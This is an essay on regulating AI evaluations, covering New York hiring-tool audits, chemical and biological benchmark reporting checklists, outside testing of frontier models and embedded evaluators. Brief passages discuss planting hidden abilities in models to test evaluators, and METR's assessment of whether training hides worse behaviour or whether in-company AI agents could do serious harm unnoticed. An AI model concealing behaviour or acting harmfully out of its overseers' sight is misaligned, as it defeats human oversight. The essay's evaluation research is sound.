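The Gujarat researchers found out which auditors were honest by measuring the pollution again, so they didn't need an accident record. Regulators can check an AI evaluator's honesty in the same way. To check skill, they could give several evaluators models with a deliberately hidden ability, like the positive controls in toxicology, and count how often each evaluator finds it. The estimates would be rough at first. If an evaluator missed the hidden ability in three of ten models, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. But regulators could pool results from year to year, and an evaluator that regularly missed planted abilities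 would lose its accreditation before it missed a real one.

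## Have AI evaluations improved where rules or norms already apply?

New York City has required outside tests of AI hiring tools since July 2023. Most of the resulting audits reveal little about how the tools treat applicants, and many employers have posted none. Developers of frontier models published fuller safety documents as legal deadlines neared, and in late 2026 two developers gave outside evaluators unusually deep access. It is much less clear that any rule has improved the tests themselves.

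### Hiring tools in New York City

Local Law 144 applies to software that scores or sorts job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have it examined every year by an independent auditor, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law calls this examination a "bias audit". Unlike an Illinois audit, it includes a test, in which the auditor calculates how the tool treated different groups.

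Suppose a tool advances 60 of 120 men (50%) and 45 of 100 women (45%). The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate, which gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. If the tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a ratio below 0.8 fails the federal four-fifths rule.

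For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for these documents in autumn 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, the researchers found 18 that had posted an audit, 13 that had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 that had posted both.

The other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies could use the same software and only one would have to audit it. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers itself exempt or is hiding a bad result, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions,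 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Some employers seem to have hidden results. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can be rational. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiff. Nearly all of the 386 ratios in the published audits were above 0.8, although auditors said many, if not most, tools on the market fell below it. The public record probably looks better than the full set of results would, as happens when drug trials go unreported.

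### What the audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because an audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 25 ratios and each has an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is about 53%.

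The city's rules specify the formula and the groups, and auditors mostly did only what the rules required. Nearly every audit covered only the required sex and race categories, leaving out others such as age and disability.

The rules specify much less about the data. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, they leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 75% of the audit reports used records of real applicants and 16% used "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real records. Some auditors made up this data by drawing applicants' scores from a random number generator, so the ratios they calculated don't measure the hiring tool. Auditors may also pool real records from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit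 that includes few or none of its own applicants.

Auditors applied the formula inconsistently. A ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Missing information about applicants could change the conclusions. In the example above, suppose the tool also rejected 20 applicants who had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women, the tool would have advanced 45 of 120 women, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.75. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8 in the worst case, a deliberately extreme one that places every applicant with missing data in one group. When they divided these applicants among the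 groups in the same proportions as the others, the figure was 28%.

The law increased the number of published tests and created work for independent auditors. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs to comply. But the audits have poor construct validity, because many of them don't measure how a particular employer's use of a tool affects its own applicants. The formula was the most precisely written part of the rules, but it could not make up for poor data.

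Compliance may also have weakened after the first year. Employers must stop using a tool if its last audit is more than a year old, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to reuse data from the same period. Others replaced the old report at the same web address, which makes the two harder to compare.

### How the city checked the audits

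In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff rang the city's hotline with test questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency. The staff also repeated the agency's review of audits that 32 companies had posted. They found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence and methods, where the agency had found one. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

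The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. That is weak reassurance, because the agency relied mainly on complaints and did not receive most of the test calls. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells the audits the law requires. But the agency declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the ones the comptroller had identified.

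Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and it advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. A larger staff could easily catch missing audits, but someone will have to read an audit's methods to find out that it was based on random numbers.

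Null compliance should be rarer among frontier developers, because laws such as Illinois's identify them by computing power and revenue, so companies have less room to exempt themselves. Frontier AI law has a closer parallel to the freedom over data, since California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests.

### What developers reported before the new rules

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat each test relates to, how the evaluators built and graded it, how they elicited the model's capabilities, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report can meet each criterion fully, partly or not at all. If a detail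 would help someone build a weapon, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the checklist rates the reporting, not the tests.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and all three then settled the disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic's report met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19, again at least partly.

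Sixteen of the 23 criteria were each met, at least partly, by one or more of the companies, so the companies could have learned a good deal from one another. But no company gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or said what result would have changed its conclusion.

OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which a model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did not explain the choice of format or its effects. If it had, readers would have known to distrust the tie, but the easier test would still have failed to separate the two models.

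Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test than Gemini did. Even so, Gemini's results look much more worrying when compared with experts' scores than with those of Google DeepMind's earlier models.

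Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but showed none of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or only recall. The test was also short, so if a model answered half the questions correctly, the 95% margin of error would be about 17 points either way.

All three reports came out before STREAM and the Code of Practice, so they provide a baseline but can't show what either changed. They also came from companies that were unusually open at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or one with too little information about these tests to score.

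### Reports since the Code of Practice and SB 53

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' practices with the Code's requirements. It found information on elicitation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For example, OpenAI gave its model 12 attempts at some hacking tasks, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50. The institute listed elicitation as "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

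The Future of Life Institute also recorded what the companies disclosed about outside testing, much of it in survey responses. The table also includes the time that Charnock and colleagues reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Company and model | Longest outside access before release | Deepest access reported | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less than a week | Early version of the model | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
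| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Version without refusal training or filters | OpenAI must approve findings from before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Queries with safety filters off | Company staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Version without refusal training or filters | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
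| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Version without refusal training or filters | Evaluators, once the model is released |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No outside testing mentioned | – | – |

Only xAI clearly exceeded the 20 business days of testing that the Code suggests, but it did not name its evaluators and had disclosed nothing about elicitation. A shorter test may be better if the evaluators are named and others can examine their methods.

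A rough before-and-after comparison is possible for one company, Anthropic. Outside evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4, released before the Code, and no longer than that with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released after it. Two releases are too few to show a trend, but they give no sign that the Code lengthened testing in its first months, when the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties. What Google DeepMind reported about Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 cannot be credited to the Code, which came out in July.

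The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached. The timing suggests that the laws contributed. But the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision.

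A fuller framework also takes little effort to produce. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a free template that marks which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53. Its wording commits the developer to state-of-the-art elicitation, and it leaves blanks for the developer's own reasoning, such as the reasons for its testing schedule. METR says that it doesn't consider the example state of the art. A developer could still adopt most of the wording in an afternoon without changing any of its tests.

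SB 53 may have changed even less. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that much of it codifies what the major companies already claimed to do. The law could still help by holding companies to those claims, but someone would have to check them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without strong outside verification, the state risks enforcing the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the New York hiring audits support its point, since the city's reviewers missed most of the problems even in public documents.

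Reporting on ordinary benchmarks also remains poor. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a public collection of benchmark results, shows that 78% of the results leave out at least one detail of the setup. The detail most often missing is the limit on answer length, which can affect the score. Most of these are general benchmarks, not tests for dangerous abilities, so the laws on frontier models were perhaps never likely to affect how their results are reported.

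### Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Before any law required it, several leading developers had promised to test for dangerous abilities. Outsiders can check such a promise only if it is specific and the developer publishes what it did. A framework without a numerical threshold is often too vague to check, because no test score would clearly count as breaking it.

By April 2025, Meta had a safety framework that relied on capability assessments. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation or outside testing for Llama 4. An outsider can't tell whether Meta did neither and broke its promise, or did both and kept the details private. The finding of null compliance among employers in New York involved the same uncertainty.

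OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published test results for the models Reed and colleagues examined, so they kept at least a basic promise to evaluate and report. The checklist scores show that keeping this promise did little to ensure the quality of the evaluations. A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse changes in version 3.0 of its policy. An evaluator who checked only the latest version would count a promise as kept even if the company had first made it easier to keep.

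### Evaluators inside the companies

The clearest change in practice came in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published that October, Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access much like its own employees'. It compared their role to that of bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

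A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. By contrast, publishing anything about GPT-5's pre-release testing had required OpenAI's approval.

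Staff-like access lets evaluators study questions that a model's answers alone can't settle. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's internal incidents, whether its training may be hiding signs of worse behaviour, and whether AI agents working inside the company could do serious harm without anyone noticing. An evaluator who could only query the model for a week could do almost none of this. The drawback is a closer relationship with the company, which still decides whom to invite and what they may see. The Gujarat experiment suggests that control over the choice of auditor matters a great deal, and the company keeps that control whether it grants staff-like access or only queries.

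Neither the Code nor any law in force required either company to go this far. Laws they expected are a more plausible influence. Both had called for mandatory requirements in the preceding months, so they had reason to show that such a system could work and to shape it before legislators did.

The summer's test break-ins probably mattered too, since they gave both companies a reason to prove themselves. But they can't be the whole explanation, because METR lists a risk-assessment exercise from February and March 2026, months before the first disclosure. The effect of public pressure is even harder to isolate, because the Future of Life Institute had been publicly comparing the companies' outside testing since at least 2025 and continued its criticism during the months of the incidents and the new bills.

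These explanations lead to different predictions. If expected law was the main cause, other developers that the same laws will cover should soon make similar arrangements. If the incidents were the main cause, developers that haven't had an embarrassing incident should be slower to follow. If both companies quietly narrow the evaluators' access once public attention moves on, that would be evidence that pressure led them to grant it, and also a good argument for writing the access into law.

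### Telling better tests from better reports

Comparing reports from before and after a law can mislead for three reasons. First, there is no control group, because the largest developers became subject to similar rules at about the same time, and companies outside the rules can copy the leaders. Second, evaluation methods were already improving, so a 2026 test should be better than a 2024 one even without legislation. Third, reports can improve while tests stay the same. For example, meeting every item on the STREAM checklist would not have made OpenAI's virology test any harder.

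A study could deal with the last problem by grading the tests and the reports separately. Researchers would obtain saved models and confidential test records from the year before a duty took effect and the year after. One team would score the published reports against STREAM. A second team, without seeing those scores or knowing which year each record came from, would rerun a random sample of the tests and put much more effort into elicitation. The gap between the new score and the developer's would show how much the developer had missed.

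Suppose that gap shrinks from 20 points to 8 at developers the law covers, and from 18 to 12 at developers it doesn't. The second group's 6-point improvement is an estimate of general progress. Subtracting it from the first group's 12-point improvement leaves 6 points that the law may have caused. If the covered developers' STREAM scores rose but their gap shrank no faster than the others', the law improved only the reports.

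With so few developers, one unusual company could distort this result. An experiment could test directly whether the written practice works when people follow it. Researchers would give evaluation teams models with a deliberately hidden ability, and randomly assign half the teams to follow a written protocol and half to use their own methods. If teams find the ability 50% of the time on their own and 80% of the time with the protocol, about 36 independent attempts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would still need the comparison of records to find out whether a law gets people to follow the practice.

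The records that the Code requires signatories to keep would provide some of the information for the comparison, but rerunning a test would also require the saved model. Researchers who want a baseline in Illinois have until the end of 2027 to collect one, before the main duties begin.
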